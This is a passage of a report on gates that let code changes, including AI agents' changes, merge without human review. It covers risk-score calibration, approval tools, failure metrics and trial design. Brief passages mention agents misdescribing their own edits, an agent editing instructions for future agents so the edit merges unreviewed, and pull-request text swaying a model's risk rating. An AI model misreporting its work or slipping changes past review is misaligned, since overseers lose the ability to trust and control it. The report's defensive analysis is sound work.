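Past records usually describe changes that people had already reviewed, so a score calibrated on them predicts the harm that remains after review. If reviewers catch half of the harmful changes, a predicted 0.06% means 0.12% without review, so a team that accepts a risk of 0.06% should set its threshold at 0.03%. If reviewers catch 90%, the threshold falls to 0.006%.

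The other difficulty is that harmful changes are rare among those with low risk scores, where the gate operates. If the true harm rate were 0.06%, about six of 10,000 changes would be harmful, but six would also be plausible if the rate were 0.03% or 0.1%. A team with a few thousand changes a year can't calibrate a score this finely. It could combine its data with another company's, or count a more common kind of harm, such as reverts, but then it would need to know how that data relates to its own rate of harmful changes.

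### Why a percentile threshold doesn't limit risk

Many teams, including Meta, avoid calibrating risk scores by setting the threshold at a percentile. Suppose an update to a coding agent doubles the probability that each change is harmful. A P50 threshold recalculated from recent changes still lets 50,000 merge without review, but 40 of them are now harmful instead of 20. In the example with a 50% catch rate, reviewing them would prevent $40 of losses per change and cost $30, so fewer changes should merge without review.

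A fixed probability threshold can account for this. If the scores double along with the danger, a change that used to score 0.04% now scores 0.08%, above the 0.06% limit, and goes to a person. But the scores rise only if the model's features reflect whatever made the changes more dangerous. If the new agent makes a kind of mistake that the features don't capture, the scores will stay low until someone notices the incidents and recalibrates.

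Percentiles let reviewers know roughly what share of changes to expect. With a fixed probability, a bad week could send almost every change to people who have no time to read it, and they might approve changes unread. A team could use both limits, merging a change without review only if it is among the safest half and its estimated probability of harm is below 0.06%, but it would have to accept that changes will sometimes wait for review. Neither limit caps the total number of failures, which also grows with the number of changes.

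Setting a target for the share of automatic merges makes the problem worse. The consultancy guide *Policy-based auto-approval*, from VirtusLab, recommends aiming for at least 60% of a team's pull requests to merge automatically each week. It also recommends checking the classification against human reviews every month and looking for reverts. Even with these checks, a team that falls short of 60% because its changes have become riskier has a reason to loosen its rules when it should keep them strict. A company can instead report the share as a result, as Vercel does in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A safer target would be a maximum harm rate, with the share of automatic merges left to vary.

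### Tools that approve on a review verdict

Many of the approval tools that teams can now buy or copy rely on a review verdict, in which a language model reads the change and decides whether it is acceptable. Most of the available tools don't use a statistical risk score like Meta's, which estimates the chance of harm, including harm from faults that nobody has found. A verdict is based on the faults that the model found, so a complicated change to a payment system can pass review with no objections and still be risky.

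GitHub released Copilot approvals in public preview on 1 September 2026. Every Copilot review now includes a verdict on whether the pull request is ready to approve, but according to GitHub this verdict doesn't affect merging by itself. Administrators can also allow Copilot to submit an approval that counts toward the number a repository requires. That option is off by default, and they can restrict it to particular file paths. If someone adds new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, so an author can't use the approval of a harmless version to merge a different one.

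Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool, in public beta since November 2026, that lets a team write its own approval policy in a file in the repository. Each rule sets how many people must approve changes to certain file paths and whether Claude may approve them too. If several rules cover the same change, the strictest applies. A rule can also depend on facts about the change, such as the number of edited lines, or on a model's answer to a question the team has written, such as how risky the change is. Approval is usually based on a verdict from Claude's code review, but a team can add its own risk rating.

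The settings are easy to misread. Anthropic warns that the author can count as one of the required people, so a rule requiring one person may mean that nobody else looks at the change. If the rule requires no one, a bot's pull request can merge without any human seeing it. Letting Claude approve changes doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change unless the team also requires a review. The policy also can't read test results, so teams have to require passing tests separately in GitHub.

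Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, criticises the more permissive of Anthropic's starter policies, which lets almost any change merge with only its author and a passing Claude review. Claude Approvals always requires a person to review changes to its own policy files and a few others, but not to the files that instruct coding agents. An agent could therefore edit the instructions for future agents, and the change could merge without a second person looking at it. Any team that uses agents should probably add those files to its eligibility rules.

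Mawer also quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that text written by a pull request's author can influence a model's rating of the request, and proposes that such ratings should only add reviewers, never remove them. Wrongly rating a change as security-related wastes one review, but wrongly rating it as routine may let a fault reach production. Under Mawer's rule, only facts such as file paths could exempt a change from review.

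This would prevent an author from getting a change merged by describing it persuasively, but it wouldn't necessarily make the exempted changes safer. A rule that exempts documentation edits of under 20 lines is a crude risk estimate, and nobody may have checked how often it is wrong. A trained scoring model that the team has tested on thousands of its own changes could be more accurate. Mawer's rule makes most sense where a language model that reads the author's own description assigns the rating, or where authors have a reason to mislead the scoring system.

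PyTorch limits automatic approval to maintainers' own changes. PyTorch (2026) announced in its May playbook for AI coding that it would build an open-source version of RADAR for maintainers who can already approve changes to the affected files. By November the tool was in use under the name GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), which describes it as an AI reviewer that approves maintainers' own pull requests. The playbook called for acceptance criteria based on a change's risk but didn't commit the project to a numerical score.

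For an eligible change, GreenLight replaces only the second human reader. A maintainer who knows that part of the code is still supposed to read the change first. PyTorch expects authors to read every line of AI-written code they submit to the main repository, and it doesn't accept unreviewed AI-written code there. The same tool would be much riskier in a company where agents submit changes that nobody has read.

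### Tools that use a score

Dash0's AutoMerge, in beta since November 2026, uses language models to score each pull request from 0 to 100 on each of several criteria, which the team can edit (*AutoMerge approves your pull requests*). The initial criteria are blast radius (how much of the system a faulty change could damage), the quality of the evidence that the change works, and the size of the change's footprint. AutoMerge approves the pull request if the weighted average reaches the team's threshold and no criterion scores below its own minimum.

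Suppose blast radius has a weight of 30%, evidence 40% and footprint 30%, and a change scores 50, 95 and 95. The weighted average is 81.5, which would pass a threshold of 80. If the team has set a minimum of 60 for blast radius, a person still has to review the change. Without that minimum, good tests could let a change merge even if a mistake in it would take down half the system.

AutoMerge sends changes to protected paths, such as billing or database migrations, straight to a person without scoring them. This keeps the rule for which changes may merge automatically separate from the score threshold. A team would have to count failures at each score level to learn how likely a change is to cause harm, because the scores aren't probabilities. A score of 80, for example, doesn't mean a 20% chance of harm.

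Greptile approves a change only if its risk level is at or below the team's chosen maximum and Greptile's own review scores it 5 out of 5. It never approves changes that it rates as critical, including those to login systems, secrets, billing and public interfaces. That protection works only if Greptile recognises such a change, so a team with important billing code should also use Greptile's filters to exclude those files by name. Unblocked's *Risk assessment* describes a product that compares each change with a policy file and labels its risk on a five-point scale. The label is meant to help people decide which changes to approve quickly, and it doesn't replace their review.

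Dash0 and Anthropic's *Claude Ship* both advise teams to start in a mode where the tool posts its decisions without acting on them. Dash0 then compares the decisions with what reviewers did and suggests turning on approvals once the two match; *Claude Ship* gives similar advice. The comparison will expose a badly written rule, but agreement with reviewers is weak evidence of safety. If reviewers approve 95% of changes, a tool that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time. If they approve most changes without reading them, a tool can match them closely without checking the changes carefully.

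## Whether the score holds for AI-written changes

Most published risk scores were trained on changes written by people. Kamei and colleagues' data predate coding agents, and the training data for the Meta models described earlier end in May 2023. These scores can still be useful for an agent's changes because much of what they measure is about the code being edited. The features that describe the author apply poorly to agents, and the predicted probabilities may be wrong even where the scores rank changes reasonably well.

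### What the features measure when an agent is the author

Experience features count an author's earlier changes. When an agent writes the changes, that count depends mainly on whose name they are recorded under. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes a developer who submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent, compared with 176 in three years without one. If the 164 count as the developer's own work, the developer's recorded experience nearly doubles in three days.

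The invented weights from the earlier scoring example show how much this can matter. Here is the four-file edit from that example under four different names:

| Author on record | Earlier changes | Contribution of experience | Total (*z*) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran engineer | 3,000 | −1.60 | −4.89 | 0.75% |
| Newcomer | 2 | −0.22 | −3.51 | 2.9% |
| Agent account shared by the whole company | 50,000 | −2.16 | −5.45 | 0.43% |
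| The same agent under a new account | 0 | 0 | −3.29 | 3.6% |

With a threshold of 0.5%, the gate would merge the agent's edit without review and send the veteran's identical edit to a reviewer. Moving the agent to a new account would multiply its predicted risk by more than eight. An agent that starts each task afresh has learned nothing from its previous 50,000 changes, unless someone recorded the lessons where it can read them. A team should probably drop this feature for agents and use their failure record instead.

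Ownership features have a similar problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a 2011 study of Windows by Bird and colleagues, in which a component's failures correlated more closely with its number of minor contributors than with its size or complexity. Minor contributors presumably knew the component less well. An agent account that edits everything can become the main owner of every component without being familiar with any of them. If ten engineers use the same agent to edit a component under their own names, the agent appears as ten minor contributors.

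The size of a change still measures how much could be wrong, but it also partly indicates which agent wrote it. In Kraishan (2026), *Not All Agents Are Equal*, the median pull request from Claude Code changed 495 lines, compared with 61 to 96 for four other agents and 52 for people. A scoring model trained on people's changes had relatively few examples that large, and those were probably major pieces of work.

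A change spread across many files is risky for people partly because human memory is limited. An agent can rename a function in 40 files without losing track, although it can still misunderstand how the files depend on each other. A weight learned from people's changes will probably exaggerate the risk of an agent's wide, mechanical edits. But such edits are not typical of agents. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 agent pull requests with 6,135 human ones and found that the agent ones had a smaller footprint.

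A file's incident history should carry over best to AI-written changes. If a file has broken production three times, it is probably hard for anyone to edit safely. History may matter more for agents because, as GitHub's reviewing guide warns, they lack information about a team's past incidents and unwritten operating limits. An engineer who remembers last year's outage will be careful around that file. Other history features, such as the time since the last edit, become less informative when agents are constantly editing every file.

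Message text is much less useful for scoring AI-written changes. A vague description from a person can mean they haven't thought the change through, but agents write fluent descriptions of good and bad changes alike. Agents also occasionally misdescribe their own edits, according to work that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to predict from agents' descriptions which pull requests would need the most review. Their text model had an AUC of 0.52, where guessing gets 0.5. This matters for models like Meta's iDiffLlama, which reads the title and test plan along with the code.

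### How agents' changes compare with people's

Much of the comparative evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues built by searching GitHub for traces left by five agents, such as branch names beginning with "codex/". The first version contained 456,535 pull requests. *AIDev* (2026) describes a larger version with 932,791, collected up to 1 August 2025. Duma and colleagues' review counts come from a subset of that version. Its agents are therefore more than a year old, which is several model generations. Studies that use AIDev also share its errors, so they are less independent than they look.

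Studies disagree about whether AI agents' changes are riskier than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tracked merged changes for 30 days to see whether a later change repaired a fault the original had introduced, using human annotators and a language model to check each pair. In the comparison period, which ended in June 2025, 3.7% of agents' changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

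Part of that gap may arise because people merge an agent's change first and correct it later when a fix takes only another prompt. The agent that made the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes. Merging first is tolerable if the first version does little harm, but a gate has to work on that version, before any fixes.

Kraishan found revert rates over 90 days of 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Cognition's agent Devin. The other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from people. But Kraishan counted any revert-style commit to the file that a change had edited most, and some of those commits may have undone something else. Much of Codex's advantage could also come from the projects that use it, because its figure covers 17,756 changes, while only 9,750 of the agent pull requests in the whole sample came from repositories that also supplied human ones.

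*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared commits by people and AI agents within the same projects, using data up to late 2025. People's commits were reverted more often than Claude Code's (1.6% against 1.1%) but less often than those of another agent, OpenHands (1.03% against 1.38%). Claude Code's commits also came just before a human bug fix to the same file a third as often as their share of all commits would predict. The bug-fix result is weaker than it looks because it leaves out fixes by agents, which would be most of the relevant fixes if agents repair most of their own faults, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found.

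Two other comparisons favour agents. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, applied SZZ to 2,275 merged changes by agents and 2,275 by people in Python projects, up to November 2025. Agents' changes were slightly less likely to contain a commit that introduced a bug, but the difference was negligible, and SZZ's errors could easily hide or create one that small. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found changes that might break other code in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's, though these rates combine all kinds of work.

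More recent data don't settle the matter. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added to 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits replaced agent-written and human-written lines at about the same overall rate, but they replaced agent-written lines to fix defects at 1.49 times the rate for human-written lines.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, re-ran that design and four others on a single dataset and found that changing one measurement choice could change each result. Xia and Miller's finding about defects depended on the method of deciding why someone had edited a line. Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when every line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the analyses allowed for lines in the same repository changing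 together.

None of these studies gave agents and people the same tasks, and people choose what to delegate. The results are consistent with agents' changes being somewhat safer or somewhat riskier than people's, but they give little support to the idea that AI authorship makes a change many times riskier. Even a moderate difference matters near a threshold. If agents' changes were 1.6 times as risky as similar human ones and the score missed the difference, a change scored at 0.06%, the break-even point in the earlier example, would have an actual risk of about 0.1%.

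#### Duplicated and insecure code

Agents may also cause harm that a score trained on incidents would miss. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often changes rewrite existing code. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, compared every new function with all the existing ones, and recorded the closest match in each pull request. These matches averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, on a scale where 1 means equivalent. Conventional measures, such as lines added and complexity, were nearly equal.

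If a team later fixes a bug in the original function, the duplicate will still contain it, and an incident investigation may never trace the problem to the change that created the duplicate. GitHub's guide cites the paper as showing that agents add more redundancy and technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder). But the duplication result comes from 617 pull requests in one Python project, crewAI. The measure also takes the highest match in each pull request, so a pull request that adds more functions has more chances to score high. Newer agents search a codebase more thoroughly before writing, which should reduce duplication, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with them.

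Newer evidence on security is more favourable to agents, although the studies used different methods. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that earlier models wrote more vulnerable Python and Java than people did. In Kraishan's sample of real pull requests from 2025, a suspicious pattern such as a hardcoded password appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its pull requests were about eight times as long as most others. A pattern search can't find a missing permission check, so these figures cover only the most recognisable mistakes.

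#### Whether newer models make different mistakes

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5. They collected 212 real merged changes, each with a fault that a later change repaired. Eleven models attempted the original tasks without being told about the faults. On average, they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but both completed the task and avoided the fault in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 24.5%. When the researchers described the fault, the models succeeded 91.2% of the time.

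This suggests that agents and people often make the same mistakes. It doesn't show that agents are worse than people, because the original developers introduced the fault in every one of these tasks. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed 92.0% of the tasks but avoided the fault in only 20.8%, so more than three quarters of its otherwise working solutions failed the tests for the fault that the human author had introduced. This overlap is mildly encouraging for a score trained on people's faults. However, the benchmark can't detect mistakes that only agents make, since every fault in it came from a human-written change that a project had merged and later repaired.

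### Models tested on agents' changes

The most useful experiment would be to train a defect model on human-written changes, then compare its accuracy on human-written and agent-written changes. No such study appears to have been published. The closest studies predict whether a project will accept a change or how much discussion it will cause.

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) used AIDev to predict which pull requests would merge. They ran the same procedure on human changes, agent changes, a natural mixture and an equal mixture. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.958, but predicting that everything would merge scored 0.957. AUC, which is more informative here, was 0.676 for the natural mixture and 0.609 for the equal one. They report that agent changes were slightly easier to classify, perhaps because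 their descriptions are more regular, and that errors were comparable for human and agent changes.

This is weak evidence that familiar features still work for agent-written changes. They didn't work very well for either group, and each model's training data came from the same mixture as its test data. Maintainers can also reject harmless changes they don't want, or accept harmful ones.

Dao and colleagues trained a model only on agents' pull requests to predict which 20% would attract the most reviews and comments. On later pull requests, it had an AUC of 0.96, and reading the 20% it ranked highest would have found 69% of those that attracted the most. On repositories it hadn't seen, its AUC fell to 0.83. Between the same two tests, the AUC of a model that used only the size of the change fell from 0.93 to 0.65, so the relationship between size and review effort depended heavily on the project.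 The full model kept an AUC above 0.95 when tested on an agent left out of its training data, which suggests that predictions of review effort transfer better between agents than between projects. The study didn't compare the model with human reviewers, and a change that needs little discussion isn't necessarily safe.

### Why retraining on agents' changes is difficult

A team could retrain its score on agents' changes, but it would have very few failures to train on. Kurup and colleagues started with 377 incident reports at Prime Video and could confidently link them to only 149 changes. At Meta's much lower incident rate of 0.17%, 10,000 agent-written changes would yield about 17 incidents. Divided among five agents, that would be three or four each, far too few to train a model. Public data also contain few failures. Only 63 of Claude Code's merged changes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues'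 study had a full 30 days of follow-up, and two of those needed a fix.

A team also has to know which changes agents wrote. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits from Claude Code by combining several kinds of evidence, but only 3.3% came from its bot account. Most were committed under other names, with a note in the commit message. Other tools leave almost no trace in individual commits, so the "human" changes in a study probably include some by AI, which would make human and AI changes look more alike than they are.

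Declared and undeclared AI changes can also differ in type. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents that disclosed themselves created new infrastructure more often than people did, while undisclosed agents showed no robust difference from people in the types of change they made. Declared agent changes alone would therefore be an unrepresentative sample for training a risk score.

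A company can identify AI-written changes by logging its own tools more reliably than a researcher can by searching GitHub, but a single label for each change, AI-written or human-written, may still be too crude. An engineer might rewrite half of an agent's change, or ask an agent to finish their own. Nearly a quarter of the agent fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined included at least one commit that an agent hadn't written. Recording the share of lines the engineer and the agent each wrote would help, though it wouldn't show who chose the approach.

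The third difficulty is that agents can change overnight. When a vendor updates a model, every engineer who uses it may get different mistakes on the same day, whereas a team of people changes gradually as members join, leave and learn. In Patel and colleagues' results, models ranged from 6.1% to 24.5% on the same tasks.

It takes a long time to detect from incident counts that a model update has made changes riskier. A team that merges 1,000 agent-written changes a month, 0.2% of which cause an incident, should expect two incidents a month. If an update doubles the risk, the team should expect four, but about one month in seven would have four or more even without the update. Faults also take time to appear. In Patel and colleagues' data, the median gap between the faulty change and its repair was 88 days, by which time the vendor may have updated the model again.

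A team can reduce the problem by staying on one model version where the vendor allows it, and by recording the version with every change. It could also test a new version before using it by giving it old tasks whose original solutions later needed repair, a method Patel and colleagues used. This takes a lot of material, since only 492 of their 11,609 candidate pairs of changes were usable after checking.

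### Scoring the source or the change

A team can record failures for each source of changes, such as an agent, a model version or a type of task, instead of training a new model. Adams and colleagues describe how Meta combines such records with a risk score. RADAR first classifies a change by its author and source, and only later applies the score. For RACER, this classification includes a 60-day record for each prompt.

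Scoring by source works best when the source does one job repeatedly. If a prompt has been used to remove unused functions 10,000 times, its failure rate is a good guide to how likely the next removal is to fail, and the team doesn't need to know which features make a removal dangerous. Scoring by change is more useful when an agent does varied work, but simple features may not separate its good changes from its bad ones. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared four signals available at merge time and found them nearly identical for agents' changes that later needed a fix and those that didn't. The exception was the number of commits within a repository. Ten times as many commits meant 6.1 times the odds of a fix. A model that reads the code might predict fixes better than these signals do.

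A record for a whole agent can mislead, because it also reflects the work people give that agent. Devin shows this clearly. Khosravani and Mockus classified its work by type and found that new features made up 45% of its pull requests but only 21% of its direct commits, while fixes rose from 27% to 46%. The choice of failure matters too. Kraishan's and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' results put the same agents in nearly opposite orders:

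| Agent | Reverted within 90 days | Needed a verified fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

A team would trust Codex most if it judged agents by reverts, but least if it judged them by fixes. Neither column controls for the type of task, so keeping a record for each type is safer than keeping one for each agent, though narrower categories have fewer failures to count.

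When a source has a short record, statisticians pull its estimated failure rate towards the overall average. Suppose 0.2% of all agent-written changes cause harm. The team could add 4 imaginary failures in 2,000 imaginary changes to every source's record. A new prompt with no failures in 500 changes would then have an estimated rate of 4 in 2,500, or 0.16%, while one with no failures in 10,000 would have 4 in 12,000, or 0.03%. The team chooses the 2,000 by judging how much sources differ, and if it has many sources, it can estimate the number from their records.

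The team can then adjust the source's rate for the individual change. If the change's features suggest three times the usual odds of harm for that prompt, the estimate rises from 0.03% to 0.1%, and a gate with a limit of 0.06% would send the change to a person. After a model update, the team could count only a tenth of the old record. The estimate for the prompt with 10,000 clean changes would go back up to 4 in 3,000, or 0.13%, and the prompt would need about 3,700 more clean changes before a typical one could merge unread again. This is slow, but better than assuming the new model is as safe as the old one.

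## Choosing which failures to count and how to test a gate

A team that wants to know whether its gate is safe first has to decide what counts as a failure. That choice can reverse the result. Codex, for example, had the lowest revert rate of three coding agents but the highest rate of verified fixes. The team then needs a fair comparison, because most of the changes a gate merges would have been harmless anyway.

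### What each kind of failure leaves out

| Outcome | What it misses | When it usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| Revert | Faults that someone repairs with a new edit | Hours to weeks |
| Incident | Faults too small to record, or that nobody traces to a change | Minutes to months |
| Failed deployment | Faults that can wait for a later fix | Minutes to days |
| Rework | Faults that nobody makes an unplanned release to fix | Days to months |
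| Escaped defect (a fault found after release) | Faults that nobody has noticed or reported | Weeks to years |
| Vulnerability | Weaknesses that nobody has looked for | Months to years |

Reverts are easy to count because the project's history records them. But engineers also revert correct changes, for example when a product launch date moves, and they fix many faulty changes without reverting them. Agents make such fixes easier, so a team's revert rate can fall without its code getting better.

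Incidents are closer to what a company cares about, but they are rare, and some appear late. If the deleted function served a nightly billing job, the failure would show up the next morning, but with an end-of-quarter job it could take three months. A team that stopped watching after 30 days would then record the merge as safe.

Counting escaped defects picks up many smaller faults, but it requires a long wait. Patel and colleagues found a median gap of 88 days, so a 30-day count would have missed more than half of the faults.

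Vulnerabilities can go undiscovered for years. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read the memory of servers running the OpenSSL encryption library, entered the code at the end of 2011, after a second developer had reviewed the change, and became public in April 2014. No team can wait that long for the result of a trial, so it has to search for vulnerabilities directly or exclude security-sensitive code from the gate.

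Adams and colleagues counted reverts and production incidents for RADAR. These counts would miss duplicated code and security holes that nobody has exploited. A team could instead compare groups on a more common outcome, such as a confirmed fault that needs a fix within 90 days, and treat any serious incident as a reason to pause. It should choose the outcome and the time window before seeing any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick ones that make the gate look good.

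### Change failure rate and the DORA surveys

The best-known measure of failure after release is the change failure rate. It comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that has studied software teams since 2014. In *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, Nathen Harvey defines it as the share of deployments that require immediate intervention, usually a rollback or an urgent fix.

In 2024, DORA added a second measure, the deployment rework rate, which is the share of deployments that are unplanned and happen because of an incident in production. Harvey (2026) explains in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that the researchers had come to see change failure rate as a proxy for how much rework a team does, and added the new measure to test that idea. The survey question is slightly broader than the definition because it covers unplanned deployments to fix any "user-facing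 bug".

In the 2025 survey, 38% of respondents put their change failure rate above 16%, and only 8.5% put it at 2% or less, according to the full report from Google (2025). These figures aren't comparable with Prime Video's 5% or Meta's 0.17%, because DORA's respondents estimated a share of deployments, while the two companies counted changes they had traced to recorded incidents.

The same survey, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, links AI use to more failures. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) used answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. They measured AI adoption by asking how much people relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve a problem. Among people with similar traits, environments and processes, those with higher adoption reported more instability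 (a combination of change failure rate and rework rate) and faster software delivery.

Google found no evidence that instability did less damage where AI adoption was higher. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout. These results don't support some engineers' argument that the extra failures don't matter if AI also helps teams fix them quickly.

The 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput. By 2025 the link with throughput had turned positive, but the link with instability remained. Harvey told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved first, because the pressure to move faster comes first and stability second. The 2025 report gives its estimates on a standardised scale, so we can't tell from the two years' figures whether the link with instability has grown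 or shrunk.

These findings are a good reason to count failures carefully, but they are weak evidence about gates. People estimated their own failure rates, and a single survey can't show that AI caused the difference. The survey was also done in mid-2025, when 61% of respondents never used AI in a mode that works without close supervision, so it mostly describes people writing code with AI's help. Few of them can have been merging agents' changes without reading them.

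*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from Confident Commit (2026), the newsletter of the testing company CircleCI, draws on more than 22 million test and build runs from August 2026. It reports that the success rate on main branches, the shared versions of the code, had recovered from a five-year low. But a failed build usually stops a fault before it reaches production, so fewer failed builds don't necessarily mean fewer failures for users.

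### How extra volume lowers the rate

A team's change failure rate can fall while its users experience more failures. Take a team that makes 1,000 deployments, each containing one change, and then adds 1,000 trivial changes written by agents:

| | Deployments | Failures | Change failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Trivial agent changes | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Total | 2,000 | 55 | 2.75% |

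The rate falls from 5% to 2.75%, although the number of failures rises by 10% and the original work is as risky as before. Gates make this distortion likely because they let through many small, safe changes. A manager who looked only at the rate might wrongly credit the gate with an improvement.

The volume of changes matters even when the failure rate stays the same. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled as its engineers adopted AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company reviewed its quality controls in response. At a constant failure rate per change, its failures would also have more than doubled.

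Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), which relies on the 2025 survey, estimates the cost of what it calls the "instability tax". Its worked example assumes that AI raises a company's deployments from 50 to 56 a year and its change failure rate from 5% to 6%. It also assumes that each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, so the expected annual cost rises from $1 million to $1.344 million. The $344,000 difference, which InfoQ (2026) highlighted, is therefore assumed rather than measured. About $120,000 of it would come from the six extra deployments even if the failure rate stayed at 5%.

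The number of changes in each deployment can also distort the change failure rate. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a deployment containing 20 changes has an 18% chance of at least one failure. A team that then deployed each change separately would cut its rate from 18% to 1% while shipping just as many faulty changes.

A team can avoid most of this confusion by reporting the number of failures next to the rate, and a separate rate for each kind of change. Harvey warns against blending figures from different teams because their circumstances differ, and the same objection applies to blending trivial and difficult changes within one team. Harvey also warns that people will game a metric once it becomes a goal. With a gate in place, they could easily lower the failure rate by splitting one trivial edit into ten.

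### Why unreviewed changes look safe

Many teams will want to compare the changes that the gate merged with the ones that people reviewed. This answers the wrong question, because the gate chose its changes for being low-risk. In the invented example below, dropping review doubles the failures among low-scoring changes, yet those changes still look three times as safe as the rest:

| Group | Changes | Failures | Failure rate |
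|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring changes, merged without review | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| All other changes, reviewed | 10,000 | 240 | 2.4% |
| The same low-scoring changes, if people had reviewed them | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |

The team can observe the first two rows, but its decision depends on comparing the first and third. A bigger sample would only make the comparison between the first two more precise. Meta's published comparison of RADAR's changes with all others has this problem, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a causal estimate.

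Comparing failures before and after the team turns on the gate doesn't solve the problem either. In the same few months, a vendor might update its agent, the team might improve its tests, or the company might launch a risky product. Any of these could change the number of failures by more than the gate does.

### Shadow mode

A team can test a gate in shadow mode before it merges anything unread. The gate records which changes it would have merged, while people review everything as usual. It should score the version that the author first submitted, because a live gate would have merged that version. Reviewers shouldn't see the gate's decision, since it could make them less careful.

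The records show how many changes the gate would merge and whether its rules work as intended. They also include changes that the gate would have merged but a reviewer stopped. If the gate would have merged 10,000 changes and reviewers fixed a harmful fault in 40 of them, a live gate would have let those 40 faults through. If another 40 harmful changes got past the reviewers, the reviewers caught about half of the harmful changes.

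The accuracy of that estimate depends on someone's judgement about which repaired faults would have caused failures, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs. Shadow mode also can't show whether authors will become less careful once the gate is live.

### Random assignment

A randomised trial can supply the missing third row of the table. When a change passes the eligibility rules and scores below the threshold, software randomly either merges it immediately or sends it to ordinary review. Apart from chance differences, the two groups should then differ only in whether they were reviewed. The trial must exclude any change that a law, standard or company control requires someone to review.

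Meta has already randomised nearly 16,000 high-risk changes to test the effect of an extra reviewer, so the method is practical for a large company. A few details can still spoil the result:

- A change must keep its assignment when its author resubmits it. Otherwise, a change that a reviewer rejected could merge unread on the second attempt.
- Reviewers shouldn't know that a change is part of the trial or has a low score.
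- The engineers who trace failures to changes shouldn't know which group a change was in, because they might be quicker to blame one that nobody reviewed.
- The team has to watch both groups for the same length of time after submission.

Assigning each change to human review or no review after its author submits it isolates the effect of the review itself. It doesn't measure whether authors become careless when they expect no review, because they can't tell which changes will get a reviewer. A company could measure both effects together by assigning whole teams to use the gate or not, but it would need dozens of teams because teams differ so much.

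### How many changes a trial needs

To compare two failure rates, a team needs roughly this many changes in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the failure rate with review and *p*₂ the rate without it. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a rise from 0.4% to 0.8%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.01192 / 0.000016, or about 5,800 changes per group.

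The last column below shows how long a team with 1,000 low-scoring changes a month would need to fill both groups:

| Failure rate with review | Failure rate without review | Changes per group | Time to fill both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 550 | 5 weeks |
| 0.4% | 0.8% | 5,800 | 1 year |
| 0.04% | 0.08% | 59,000 | 10 years |
| 0.4% | 0.5% | 70,000 | 12 years |

Most teams can therefore run a useful trial only on a fairly common outcome, such as verified fixes. If they count only incidents, the agents and the codebase will have changed completely before the trial ends. A company of Meta's size could also test rarer outcomes. RADAR has reviewed 25,000 changes on its busiest days, so even the trial in the third row might take only a few weeks, plus the time it takes for failures to appear.

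The trial also estimates the catch rate among low-scoring changes, which is 1 − *p*₁/*p*₂. A rise from 0.4% to 0.8% means reviewers were catching half of the harmful changes. The last row corresponds to a catch rate of 20%, so a trial with 5,800 changes per group would probably fail to detect the benefit of review that weak.

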